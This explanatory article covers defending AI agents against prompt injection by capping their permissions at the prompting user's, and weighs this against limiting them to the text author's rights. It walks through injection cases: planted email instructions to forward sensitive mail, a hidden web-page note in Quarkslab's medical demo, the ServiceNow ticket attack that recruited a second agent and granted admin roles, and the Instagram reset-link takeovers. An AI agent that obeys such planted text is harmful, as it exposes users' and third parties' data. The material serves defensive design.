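# Limiting an AI agent to the permissions of the user who prompts it, as a defence against prompt injection

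## How an agent comes to misuse authority it was lent

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read data and act in other systems. Besides answering a question about a meeting, as a chatbot can, an agent can open the calendar, move the meeting and write to the people who were coming. For that it needs permission to use the calendar and the mailbox, which it usually gets from a person or company that already has it. But the agent also reads text by strangers, who can phrase that text as an instruction, an attack security researchers call prompt injection. If the agent follows the instruction, it uses its borrowed permission for the stranger. One proposed defence leaves the model as it is but lets the agent do only what the person prompting it may do.

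### From a prompt to a tool call

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, divides an agent into three parts in its issue brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*. These are the model, the tools it can call, and the harness, which is the software that links the two. The harness assembles the prompts, runs the tools and keeps track of a task over many steps.

Suppose a user types a request for a summary of the morning's email. The harness puts that sentence into a prompt, together with standing instructions from the operator (the company that runs the product) and a list of available tools, such as tools to search mail, open a message and send one. The model only produces text from this prompt and cannot open a mailbox itself, so it writes a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given values. In this case, it calls the search function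 with this morning's date. The harness recognises the format and turns the call into a request to the mail server.

This is the first step that requires a credential. The mail server rejects anonymous requests, so the harness attaches an access token, a string that the mail provider issued when the user connected the mailbox to the agent. The server looks up the token, finds that it represents this user and permits reading mail, and returns the messages. The harness adds them to the text the model has already processed and runs the model again. The model may then produce another tool call, perhaps to open a long message, and the loop continues until the model produces an answer for the user instead.

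The server checks only the token. It never receives the prompt, so it cannot determine which sentence in it led to the call.

Many companies give an agent a service account instead of the user's credential. A service account belongs to a program and often has access to many users' data. The loop runs the same way, but the mail server applies the service account's permissions, no matter which employee typed the request.

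Personal agents on sale in December 2026 act through whatever accounts the user connects. OpenAI's Dots, assistants inside ChatGPT that keep working between chats, reached subscribers paying $20 a month on December 2. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* for Fortune, reported that they can browse the web, send email and buy things, depending on which accounts the user has opened to them. Each dot has its own computer, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), but it works across the user's apps. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, noted that it can also sign in to websites with logins from ChatGPT's own password manager or 1Password. With 1Password, the model never receives the password. The dot still stays signed in until the session expires, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). Hiding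 the password keeps an attacker from learning it but doesn't limit what the dot can do on the site once it is signed in.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who tries to make the agent break its operator's rules. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) mentions someone who tricked a car dealership's chatbot into selling them a car for $1.

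In indirect prompt injection, a third party who needs no access to the agent plants instructions in content that the agent will read later. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find apartments that meet certain criteria. An advertiser has written into a listing that the agent must pick it whatever the user prefers, and the user gets a worse recommendation. The example is mild but close to current use, since OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* includes watching for apartments across websites among a dot's everyday jobs.

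The user often cannot see the planted text. Slides from a University of Texas computing course, *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, show an email with a hidden block in its code. The mail program displays an ordinary missed-delivery notice, but the model receives the code, including the hidden block.

An attacker can put such a block into one of the emails that the user wants summarised, with the instruction that the Frontier Model Forum uses as its example, to collect sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them to the attacker. The harness fetches the morning's mail with the user's token and adds it, including the planted instruction, to the model's text. If the model follows the instruction, it produces a correctly formed call to search for the sensitive messages and then another to send them. The harness attaches the user's token to both calls, as it did before, and the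 server sends the messages because the token covers sending mail. The attack requires no stolen password, and every component outside the model works as intended.

### Can the model learn to tell the difference?

In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that there may never be a model that follows its user and treats everything else only as information. Such a model would be the obvious remedy for prompt injection. The article disputes the comparison with SQL injection, which many of the security professionals who receive the NCSC's guidance find natural.

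Programs query databases in a language called SQL. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of SQL into, for instance, the name field of a web form, and the database runs it as a command. Parameterised queries cure this flaw because databases can distinguish commands from data. The program sends the command and the user's data separately, and the database engine never interprets the data as a command, whatever it contains.

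A language model does not inherently separate instructions from data. It predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the tokens so far. David C imagines a recruiter's system that gives a model each CV with an instruction to score it, and a candidate who hides a line in their CV ordering the model to approve them. The developer sees the instruction and the CV as different kinds of thing, but the model receives them as a single run of text. Developers can train models to give priority to instructions from the right source, mark untrusted passages, or scan for attacks. In David C's view, these measures all impose a distinction that the technology itself lacks, so they can make a successful attack less likely but cannot rule it out. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after the "confused deputy", an older class of software flaw, and advises designers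 to plan for the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be unsuitable for it.

Schneier had made a similar argument in 2024, using the telephone network as his example. In the 1960s, voices and switching commands travelled down the same line, so a whistle at 2,600 hertz could get someone a free call from a pay phone. AT&T could change the tones, but the abuse ended only when a new system moved the commands to a separate channel. The same fix is hard to apply to language models, because their usefulness comes from letting the text they read change what they do. Schneier is a little more hopeful than David C, though, and expects that researchers will one day separate commands from data.

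This argument is based on how the models work and does not establish how often they fail. With enough training, a model without any built-in boundary might follow planted text so rarely that it would not matter in practice.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, measured how often these attacks succeed through a public competition. 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models in 41 scenarios. In one scenario, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails, and a spoofed marketing message contains instructions to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no hint of it in its final reply. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts against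 Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The conditions favoured the attackers, who could read the whole conversation in advance and knew exactly which tool call they wanted to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not a measure of how often such attacks happen in the world. But successes against each model kept rising roughly in line with attempts. Even a success rate of half a percent means one success in every two hundred attempts on average, and emails cost almost nothing to send.

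Those models date from 2025, and there is less evidence on the newer ones that have replaced them. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in such a result. It also describes its benchmark as the only one known to succeed against Gemini 4 Carbon, which, if right, means that this model withstands the attacks in all the others. Rankings of the models also deserve some suspicion. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the testing firm Gray Swan replayed 85 recorded agent tasks, each from a point where an outsider could have inserted text. The report urges caution in comparing models because the automated attacker had trained against Claude models and a replay on a different model can go wrong for reasons unrelated to the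 attack.

OpenAI's help page *Elevated Risk labels* also counts prompt injection among the risks that the industry's safeguards do not yet fully address. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), most of the known attacks on ChatGPT that try to extract private information fail because the model refuses. But the article also reproduces an attack email from 2025 that posed as a colleague's follow-up on a restructuring and worked in half of the test runs. Much like the NCSC, OpenAI recommends building the system so that a manipulated agent can do only limited harm.

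### The compiler and the billing file

Limiting the harm means limiting authority. Programs misused authority long before they contained language models. The older class of flaw that David C had in mind gets its name from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988). The paper recounts a "nearly true" episode from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. A customer who ran the compiler could specify a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare also wanted to know which features of the programming language people used, so its engineers made the compiler write statistics to a file called STAT, also in SYSX. Because customers were not supposed to write to that directory, the engineers gave the compiler a special right, the "home files license", to write to files in its own directory.

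The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called BILL. One customer learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. When the compiler tried to open BILL for writing, the operating system allowed it because the compiler held the home files license, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy finds a fault in each of the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to SYSX, but the directory did not have that name when the programmers wrote the code, and some customers might have legitimate access to it. It could refuse to write to BILL, but BILL was not the only sensitive file. The code that wrote the output was correct until the compiler received its license.

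Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, the customer who ran it and the license. The compiler was supposed to use the license to write the statistics and the customer's authority to write the debugging output, but it had no way to specify which authority applied to which file. Tymshare first added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities. Under the customer's authority, the attempt to write to BILL would have failed. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* had defined in 1975 as unforgeable tickets, each proving that its holder may use the object it names. The customer would give the compiler a ticket for the output file instead of a name, and a customer with no right to BILL would have no ticket for it.

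An agent with a service account is in much the same position as the compiler, because it uses its own rights to carry out requests from people who have few rights. A personal agent that holds only its user's token differs in that all its authority comes from one person, but it cannot distinguish between the people whose text it reads.

### Permissions, tokens and the check on each call

Saltzer and Schroeder also set out eight principles for designing protection, two of which recur in almost all later work on limiting agents. Under least privilege, every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires, so that an accident or error does less damage. The home files license broke this rule because it let the compiler write to every file in SYSX when it needed to write to only one.

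Complete mediation requires a check of authority on every access to every object. Tymshare's system did make a check before it opened BILL, but it checked whether the compiler had permission to write there, which it did, when it should have checked whether the customer had permission. Saltzer and Schroeder saw that their principle depends on a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. They were also wary of remembered results, which a system has to update whenever someone's rights change. A user who approves a dot's sign-in once and leaves it signed in is relying on a remembered result.

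A principal is a person or program to which a system grants permissions, and a permission is a form of access, such as reading a file or writing to it. The prompting user is the authenticated person whose request started the agent's task. When the harness sends a request with an access token, the token identifies whose authority the request has, and how much. The token's scope is the set of operations it permits, so a token whose scope covers only reading mail cannot be used to send it. Scopes tend to be coarse. One that covers sending mail usually covers any message to any address, and the user grants it once, when connecting the account.

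Per-call authorization is a finer control, in which code outside the model checks whether each tool call, with its particular values, may go ahead. It can allow a message to a colleague and block the same message to an unknown address. Because the check runs in ordinary code, a planted instruction cannot override it. But the code has to compare the call with somebody's permissions, and the common identity standards do not specify whose. As the Frontier Model Forum observes, the designers of those standards assumed predictable software and a single authenticated principal, whereas an agent acts for one person while processing text written by many.

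An agent's permissions could be limited in several ways. A user limit would restrict it to the permissions of the user who prompts it. An author limit, which David C relays as an attractively simple idea, would restrict it to those of whoever wrote the text it has just read. A task limit would let it do only what the present job needs, even if the user is allowed to do more. The agent could also be a principal in its own right, with an identity and permissions that belong to no user.

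## The case for limiting the agent to its user's permissions

Under the user limit, code outside the model checks each tool call against the permissions of the user who prompted the agent. If that user could take the same action on the same resource, the call may go ahead. Otherwise it fails, regardless of what is in the model's context.

For an exact statement, treat a permission as a pair made up of an action and a resource, such as reading a certain ticket or sending mail from a certain mailbox. Let P(u) be the set of all the pairs that user u may carry out. The agent, a, often has a ceiling of its own, C(a), which the operator sets for everyone who uses it. A calendar assistant might have a ceiling that covers reading and moving events and nothing else. When u prompts a, the agent may carry out only the pairs that belong to both sets:

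allowed(u, a) = P(u) ∩ C(a)

For an agent with no ceiling of its own, the rule reduces to P(u).

The intersection is never larger than P(u), so giving the agent a more powerful account doesn't let users do anything through it that they couldn't already do. An agent that runs on a service account with no check on the user has the permissions C(a), whoever the user is. Tymshare's compiler, in Hardy's story, had even more authority, because it could write to a file if either the customer's permissions or its own license allowed it. Its permissions were the union P(u) ∪ C(a), which included the billing file only because of the license.

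Limiting the compiler to the permissions it shared with the user would have protected the billing file, but it would also have stopped the compiler from writing its usage statistics, because customers had no right to that file either. Limiting an agent to its user's permissions therefore suits work that the agent does for that user. Work for the operator, or work that requires more rights than the user has, needs another source of authority.

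### Ten thousand tickets and one

Suppose a company keeps 10,000 support tickets and connects an agent to them through a service account that can read them all. Sam, a customer, has opened one ticket and may read only that one. Dana, an administrator, may read every ticket.

Without the user limit, Sam's requests run with the service account's permissions. Sam might innocently ask how other customers fixed the same error, and the model might fetch their tickets to answer. A malicious user could ask for any ticket that contains a card number. The operator can add a standing instruction to discuss only Sam's ticket, but the privacy of the other 9,999 tickets then depends on the model following that instruction every time.

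With the user limit, the code that handles the tool call takes Sam's identity from the login session and looks up which tickets Sam may read. P(Sam) contains one ticket and the agent's ceiling contains 10,000, so the intersection contains one. Sam can claim to be Dana, and the model may act on the claim and request every ticket, but the check uses only the session, not the conversation. The limit must also apply to searches. If the search tool ran over all 10,000 tickets and the limit applied only when the agent opened one, the search results could reveal names and subject lines.

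The limit works the same way if somebody else wrote the instructions. Suppose an attacker gets a file attached to Sam's ticket, with a hidden instruction to collect every ticket that mentions a password. Even if the model follows that instruction exactly, the agent will return nothing beyond Sam's ticket.

Dana and the agent's service account can both read all 10,000 tickets, so limiting the agent to Dana's permissions doesn't reduce what it can read. The service account's own limits still apply, so if Dana is allowed to delete tickets but the service account can only read them, Dana's agent can't delete any. When Sam prompts the agent, the rule cuts the number of tickets it can read from 10,000 to one. An attacker therefore has far more to gain from deceiving Dana's agent than Sam's.

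### How MITRE, OWASP and Android word the rule

Several publishers of security guidance recommend a version of this rule. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them. Under defence AML.M0027, as reproduced in PromptRiskDB's *Single-User AI Agent Permissions Configuration*, an agent that represents a single user "should not be granted permissions that the user would not be granted" in the same system or organisation. The entry also recommends least privilege, delegated access from the user's account, and a procedure for retiring the agent when it is no longer needed. The benefits it describes apply after an attacker has compromised the agent, when inherited permissions limit how far the attacker can misuse the agent's tools or collect data and credentials from the databases it searches.

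MITRE lists limiting an agent to its user's permissions as a defence against some attacks, but not against prompt injection itself. In February 2026 it investigated OpenClaw, an open-source agent that works across its users' systems without continuous supervision, and listed defences against most of the attack techniques it found (MITRE, 2026). It lists the permission limit as a defence against web pages that compromise the agent when it visits them, poisoned memory, and theft of the credentials the agent holds. For prompt injection, it lists only guardrails around the model and a restriction on calling tools in response to untrusted data. For exfiltration through the agent's tools, it adds human approval but again omits the permission limit. MITRE doesn't explain these omissions, but they make sense, because an agent limited to a user's permissions can still email any files that the user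 is allowed to email.

OWASP, an open-source security community, recommends limiting an agent to its user's permissions as a remedy for "excessive agency", its name for the flaw that lets an AI system do damage when the model's output is wrong or manipulated. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* gives the example of a tool that should read the current user's documents but connects to the document store through a privileged account with access to everybody's. OWASP advises carrying out each action "in the context of that specific user", and with the minimum privileges necessary. The second requirement is stricter, and closer to limiting the agent to what its task needs, because a user usually has many privileges that the task does not require. OWASP also wants the downstream system, such as the document store, to decide whether an action is allowed, instead of the model. It cites Saltzer and Schroeder's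 principle of complete mediation, under which that system must check every request.

OWASP published the 2026 edition of its list of the ten main risks for language-model applications in August. Excessive agency rose from sixth in the 2025 list to third, behind prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. The security firm Citadelo compared the two editions in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) and reports that the new one draws on 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases. Citadelo also reports that OWASP states plainly in the new edition that nobody can prevent prompt injection, so designers must assume that an attacker will fool the model.

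A working draft of the new edition kept the sentence about the user's context. In May, a contributor proposed extending it to chains of agents (xmuruaga, 2026, *LLM06*). In the proposal's example, a user with no right to approve refunds asks a support agent to prepare a large one. The support agent passes the job to a finance agent, which runs on a privileged account. The refund goes through because the finance agent checks only that the request came from a trusted agent. To prevent this, the finance agent would have to check the permissions of the user who started the chain, which requires passing that user's identity along with the request.

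Google's guidance for Android developers, *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, calls the rule "per-user permissions". The model should act with the user's own permissions, not through a broader account belonging to the app, so that it can do nothing the user couldn't do. As in OWASP's advice, the backend must check each request itself.

MITRE's version governs what an administrator grants when configuring the agent, while OWASP's and Android's govern each action as it happens. The two approaches have much the same effect for a personal assistant with one owner, but not for the ticket agent, because no fixed set of permissions suits both Sam and Dana. MITRE has a separate entry for agents that serve several users or need more rights than an ordinary user, which PromptRiskDB reproduces as *Privileged AI Agent Permissions Configuration*. The formula with P(u) describes the per-action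 version, where the permitted set changes with the user who prompts the agent.

### A right the user lacks and an order from a stranger

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) provides definitions precise enough to work out which attacks the user limit stops. They start from a permission graph whose points are "sources", which include users, files, databases, web pages, tools and the agent itself. An arrow from one source to another means that the first has permission to access or influence the second. For example, user A has an arrow to A's calendar but not to user B's. The agent also has its own arrows, which it needs to work for anyone. Separately, the system keeps a list of the sources it has currently authenticated, which would include a logged-in user but not a recipe blog.

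In this scheme, a confused deputy attack occurs when the agent accesses a target that it has an arrow to but the user does not. Siu and colleagues imagine an employee who asks an agent to show everyone's salaries. The agent has access to the human resources database for administrative work, but the employee does not. If the agent runs the query, it extends its own access to the employee.

The user limit rules out this attack by definition. The agent can act on a target only if both it and the user have permission to do so, but the attack requires a target that the user has no permission to act on. This holds however the request is worded and however the model interprets it.

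Indirect prompt injection occurs when an agent acts on an instruction from a source the system has not authenticated, and the action does not serve the user's task. The second condition is needed because people often want an agent to follow a stranger's instructions. For example, an agent helping to cook dinner should follow a recipe's instruction to bake at 350°F, even though the recipe comes from an unauthenticated website. Both conditions are met if the user asks only for a summary and the agent obeys an email telling it to send all customer data to an outside address.

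Neither condition depends on the user's permissions. If the employee who asked for the summary may read the customer data and send email, the user limit allows both of the calls that the attacker wants. It blocks an injected instruction only when carrying it out would require access the user doesn't have, as in the attack on Sam's ticket. There, the limit prevents the confused deputy part of the attack, but the model still follows the attacker's instruction, and the attacker can still use whatever Sam may use.

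Such an action can look ordinary. In one of the paper's examples, an agent ordering ingredients for dinner finds a line in the recipe telling it to pay with a particular card. Siu and colleagues first count this as a security violation because only the user should choose the card, even though the purchase serves the task. But their formal test for a secure action, a page later, allows an instruction from an unauthenticated source if the resulting action serves the task, so the payment passes. Limiting the agent to the user's permissions can't settle whether the payment is secure, because the user is allowed to pay with either card.

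The framework also suggests why many engineers would start with the user limit, even though it solves the smaller problem, the confused deputy. A program can detect a confused deputy by looking up who the user is and what the user may access. Databases and operating systems have stored this information for decades, and Siu and colleagues describe their graph as ordinary access control adapted to agents. To detect an indirect injection by their definition, a program would have to work out which piece of text caused the model to make a particular call. They call that an open problem in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and regard the existing methods as coarse approximations. The program would also have to judge whether the call serves the task, usually with a second language model, which an attacker might mislead too.

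Their definitions assume one agent working for one authenticated user. They do not specify how permissions should pass from one agent to another, which is the situation in the refund example.

### A medical assistant with a careful prompt

The French security company Quarkslab built a small application to show where the permission check has to be. Its fictional medical assistant, FailMed AI, lets patients log in, view their records and ask a chatbot about them. The chatbot's model can call a function that fetches the medical history for a given patient number. The tester logs in as John Doe, patient 1.

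In the first version, the operator's standing instructions described the function but set no restrictions. The tester gave another patient's number, asked for that patient's history and received it. The function passed the number to the database, and nothing between the model and the records checked whether it belonged to the person who had logged in.

Quarkslab then added a sentence to the instructions that limited the assistant to the records of the patient currently logged in. The same request now failed. Next, the tester gave the assistant a web page about a diabetes study. The page's code contained a comment, invisible to an ordinary reader, that was written to look like a system note and stated that an accurate analysis required the full history of patient 2. The assistant fetched the history and printed it.

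The repair was a few lines inside the function that read the user's number from the login session, compare it with the number the model supplied, and refuse the request if they differ. In a shorter version, the function takes no patient number and always returns the record of whoever has logged in. This resembles Hardy's preference for tickets over file names, because the model has no name to get wrong. When Quarkslab restored the original, careless instructions and repeated the attack with the web page, the function denied the request.

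The application was built to be vulnerable, and the model was Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024. A current model might well ignore a crude note in a web page, so the demonstration is weak evidence of how often such attacks succeed today. The result for the repaired function applies more readily to current models, because the function compares two numbers and the outcome doesn't depend on which model made the request. Quarkslab concludes that the confused deputy problem "isn't an AI issue; it's an authorization issue". Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, on guidance that AWS security specialists helped to write, makes much the same point in its title.

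The repair did not make the model less susceptible to injected instructions. It presumably still treated the hidden note as a genuine instruction and tried to fetch the record, but the attack failed because patient 2's history was outside John Doe's permissions. A note requesting John Doe's own history would have passed the check, and if the application had a tool for sending messages, that history could have gone to the attacker.

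### The Instagram takeovers

A much larger failure of the same kind happened in the spring of 2026. Meta had given Instagram users an AI-assisted tool called High Touch Support to help them get back into accounts they were locked out of. Users could ask its chatbot to email them a password reset link. Attackers found that they could name somebody else's account and supply their own email address. SecurityWeek reports that in many cases they only had to ask the chatbot to send the link there. They could then set a new password and take over the account, unless its owner had switched on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone.

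The takeovers began on April 17 and Meta discovered them on May 31, according to a company filing cited in Gizmodo's *Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached*. The accounts reportedly included those of the Obama White House, the cosmetics chain Sephora and the senior enlisted member of the US Space Force. The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* lists 20,225 people affected, including 30 Maine residents.

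That number is probably too high. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, says the company counted users whose password somebody had reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication, and whose account an outsider had probably entered. Some of those resets may have come from the real owners, for whom the tool was intended, so Meta calls its count for Nebraska, 37 users, an upper bound. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, from this week in security, instead presents the count as a minimum, "at least" 20,225 people.

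Meta says the tool "functioned as intended" and the fault was in separate code, though press reports mostly described hackers tricking a chatbot. That code should have compared the address in the request with the address on file for the account, but a bug prevented it from doing so. Meta has reasons to defend its AI product, but its explanation is consistent with the attack. The attackers didn't have to hide text in a web page or talk the model out of its rules. They asked for a reset link to be sent to an address they supplied, which the tool routinely did for honest users. An ordinary web form connected to the same faulty code would have sent the same links, and even a chatbot that had resisted every known injection could have sent them. A more suspicious model might have refused some of the requests, but the model should never have been responsible for establishing who owned an account.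 Meta promised to fix the address check before bringing the tool back.

The case supports the user limit a little less directly than the Quarkslab demonstration does. The limit assumes an authenticated user, but people who have lost access to their account can't log in, so they have only an anonymous visitor's permissions until they prove who they are. Such a visitor may request a reset link for an account, but only to the address on file, so the check has to cover the values in the call as well as the type of action. A limit that checked only function names against a list of what visitors may do would have allowed all of the takeovers.

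### When the attacker controls the model

The best argument for the user limit is that it holds even if the attack on the model succeeds completely. Suppose the attacker can directly choose every tool call and its values. The code outside the model still checks each call against P(u) ∩ C(a), so the attacker can do no more through the agent than the user could have done. The argument doesn't depend on how the model was trained or which injections its developers have seen before.

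Defences inside the model can't give this kind of assurance. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, about one attempt in two hundred succeeded against even the most resistant model. If the ticket agent ran on its service account with no check on the user, one successful attack could expose 10,000 tickets, whereas with the user limit the same attack in Sam's session exposes one. The two defences complement each other, because better training makes successful attacks rarer and the user limit reduces the damage from those that still occur. The user limit is much easier to verify, because an engineer can test it by sending forbidden calls straight to the ticket system, without involving a model.

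Limiting the agent to its user's permissions also protects against the model's mistakes. OWASP defines excessive agency by the damage an unreliable output can cause, and lists facts invented by the model as a trigger alongside prompt injection. If the model confuses two ticket numbers while working for Sam and requests a stranger's ticket, the permission check blocks the request just as it would block an attacker's.

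Companies that sell agents now give this reasoning in their advice, as do companies that test them. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for heads of security, requires that authorization still work when an agent is mistaken or misaligned (pursuing aims its operators did not intend). It also recommends that every access request establish whom the agent is acting for. When OWASP (2026) announced its new resources in September, Steve Wilson, founder of the top-ten list, called for enforceable controls on what AI systems can access, "assuming AI will sometimes fail or be fooled".

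The guarantee depends on some ordinary engineering. The code has to take the user's identity from a source the model can't write to, such as the login session, and pass it to whichever system makes the decision. Every route to the data needs the check, since one faulty route was enough at Instagram. The permissions also have to be right. If a careless administrator has given Sam access to a shared folder of contracts, the agent is allowed to read them too.

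Even when all of this works, the protection depends on who the user is. OpenAI warns that a valid credential does not by itself establish which actions somebody has authorized. For example, Dana has permission to read 10,000 tickets, many of them written by strangers. Any of those strangers can put an instruction in a ticket that Dana's agent will later read with Dana's permissions.

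## The case for following the author of the text

If a stranger's ticket makes Dana's agent delete a record, the user limit checks only whether Dana may delete it. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, distinguish two things that a system should establish before it allows a tool call. The first is how authority passed from the user through the operator to the agent. The second is where each piece of text came from, and whether the text behind the call has any right to cause it. A system that applies only the user limit has no record of where the text came from, so it can't detect when an outsider's text causes a call under the user's authority.

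### The administrator and the planted ticket

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to run help desks and other internal services. In 2025 Aaron Costello, who led research at the security company AppOmni, tested the agents in ServiceNow's Now Assist product. Costello created a user who could open tickets but not read anybody else's. The access rules blocked this user from reading ticket INC0000001, which held sensitive details.

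As this user, Costello opened a new ticket, INC0000002, and put an instruction in its description field. Any agent that read the ticket was to copy the description of INC0000001 into INC0000002 before doing its original job. An agent without the tools to do this could look for another agent that had them.

ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. Two agents were available on a channel that only an administrator could use. One read and categorised tickets, and the other could read, create and update records in a wide range of tables. When the administrator set the first agent to work on the new ticket, it followed the planted instruction and recruited the second. The sensitive description ended up in INC0000002, where the user who had opened that ticket could read it.

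Each access along this path was permitted. The low-privileged user could write in INC0000002 and read it afterwards, and the administrator could read and update both tickets. The user had no right to read INC0000001, but no component checked for that right because the user never made the request. By default, Now Assist agents run with the permissions of whoever started the interaction, so the platform applied the user limit correctly, but this did not stop the attack.

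In other trials, more elaborate instructions led an agent to give the attacker's account the administrator role. When the system could send email, Costello could also get it to send the contents of records outside the company.

ServiceNow told Costello that it intended these behaviours, and it updated its documentation to explain the risks more clearly. Costello likewise told The Hacker News that the discovery "isn't a bug in the AI" but the expected result of certain default settings. By default, agents published to the same channel join one team, where each can discover and call on the others.

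AppOmni recommends configuring tools that alter records or send email to run in supervised mode, where the user approves each action. It also says administrators should leave off a setting that lets all of an agent's tools run unsupervised if any one of them does. They should divide agents into separate teams, so that one that reads tickets can't recruit a more powerful one, and watch for agents that stray from their original task. AppOmni sells a product for this monitoring. These measures reduce the number of tools an injection can reach or require a person to approve their use, but an administrator's agent still has an administrator's permissions after it has read a stranger's ticket.

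### Permissions that drop as the agent reads

The author limit would remove those permissions. It comes from a discussion on X between Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about prompt injection, and Baibhav Bista. They proposed that once a model processes information from some party, "the privileges it has drops to that of the party". David C endorsed the idea in the NCSC's article, using email as the example. Nobody would give a random outsider access to privileged tools, so a model processing that outsider's email shouldn't have access to them either.

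An agent usually reads text by several people, and the rule has to say what happens then. It also has to prevent Sam's agent from gaining rights when it reads a note by Dana. An intersection takes care of both. Let W be the set of people, w₁ to wₙ, who wrote the text that the agent has read so far in the task. The formula for the user limit then gets one more term for each of them:

allowed(u, a, W) = P(u) ∩ C(a) ∩ P(w₁) ∩ … ∩ P(wₙ)

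Each new author can remove permissions from this set but not add any. In the ServiceNow test, W contained the low-privileged user once the agent read INC0000002. That user had no permission to read INC0000001, so the agent's attempt to fetch it would have failed, even though the administrator could read it.

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026) develop a rule of this kind in detail in *Conflux*. Their system permits an action only if every principal who influenced it may perform that action under the organisation's existing access rules. They also prove that no defence can enforce such a rule by examining the text alone. Suppose an agent reads the same text in two runs and proposes the same action each time, but the text's author is allowed to perform that action in only one of them. A defence that sees only the text can't tell who wrote it, so it must treat both runs alike and either block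 the legitimate action or allow the illegitimate one.

In the worked example, Ava asks an agent to create a calendar event, which Ava is allowed to do. If the agent has also read a document by an outsider, the system counts the outsider among the people who influenced the action. Outsiders may not create events in this calendar, so the system refuses. Because the decision depends on the outsider's permissions and not on the document's content, the system doesn't need to detect injections, but it also refuses when the document is harmless.

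The rule depends on an accurate record of who wrote what. If Ava pastes an attacker's text into a new document and the system lists Ava as its only author, the attacker is missing from W. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt therefore require each new document to inherit every author of the material that went into it, and their system does not act on text whose author is unknown. Their proof that no action exceeds the authority of anyone behind it assumes an accurate record for every input that influences the model.

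What counts as an action also matters. The core of Conflux covers actions with outside effects, and leaves the right to read a document, the choice of recipient and the values in a call to separate checks. If the low-privileged user in the ServiceNow test was allowed to update tickets, a check on "update a ticket" alone would have allowed the copying. The formula above treats reading INC0000001 as a separate permission, so it stops the attack one step earlier.

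Operating systems had a similar rule long before AI agents existed. In 1977 Kenneth Biba described a model that sorts programs and files into levels of integrity by how much they can be trusted. Under its low-water-mark rule, a program that reads a less trusted file drops to that file's level and can no longer alter anything above it. LOMAC, a later system, applied this rule to ordinary operating systems. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt note that it caused the same conflict between security and usefulness that agents now face.

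Ranking people by permission level loses information that intersecting their permissions keeps. Suppose a bookkeeper may pay invoices but not change software, and a programmer may do the reverse. Neither outranks the other. Under the intersection rule, an agent working for a director with both rights could still pay invoices after reading the bookkeeper's notes, but could do neither task after also reading the programmer's.

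The low-water mark is also useful for agents that keep notes between tasks. In *ClawMMU* (2026), a design for agent memory, anything the agent derives from several sources gets the lowest authority among them. Without this rule, an instruction from an outsider's email could stay in the agent's memory and take effect in a later task, when the email was no longer in the agent's context.

### Dana's agent after one ticket

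Dana's agent starts the day able to read 10,000 tickets. When it opens Sam's ticket, Sam joins W, and the agent can then read only that ticket. An attacker who has hidden an instruction there can't make the agent collect other customers' passwords, but the agent also can't open the next ticket in Dana's queue.

Suppose Sam's ticket asks for a refund and Dana, who has the authority to grant one, tells the agent to pay it. Sam isn't allowed to issue refunds, so once the agent has read Sam's ticket, it can't issue one either. This is a serious problem for a help desk, because much of its work is doing things for customers that they may not do themselves. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* reports that the proposal David C cited would, as its author acknowledged, "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

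The limit interferes less with an agent's work when the text comes from colleagues. In another of Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's examples, Ava asks an agent to update a customer's record with a status from a report by Ben. If Ava and Ben are both allowed to update that record, the agent proceeds normally. The author limit therefore restricts the agent little within a team that shares rights, but severely when it handles text from outside, which is the source of most of the danger and also of much of the work.

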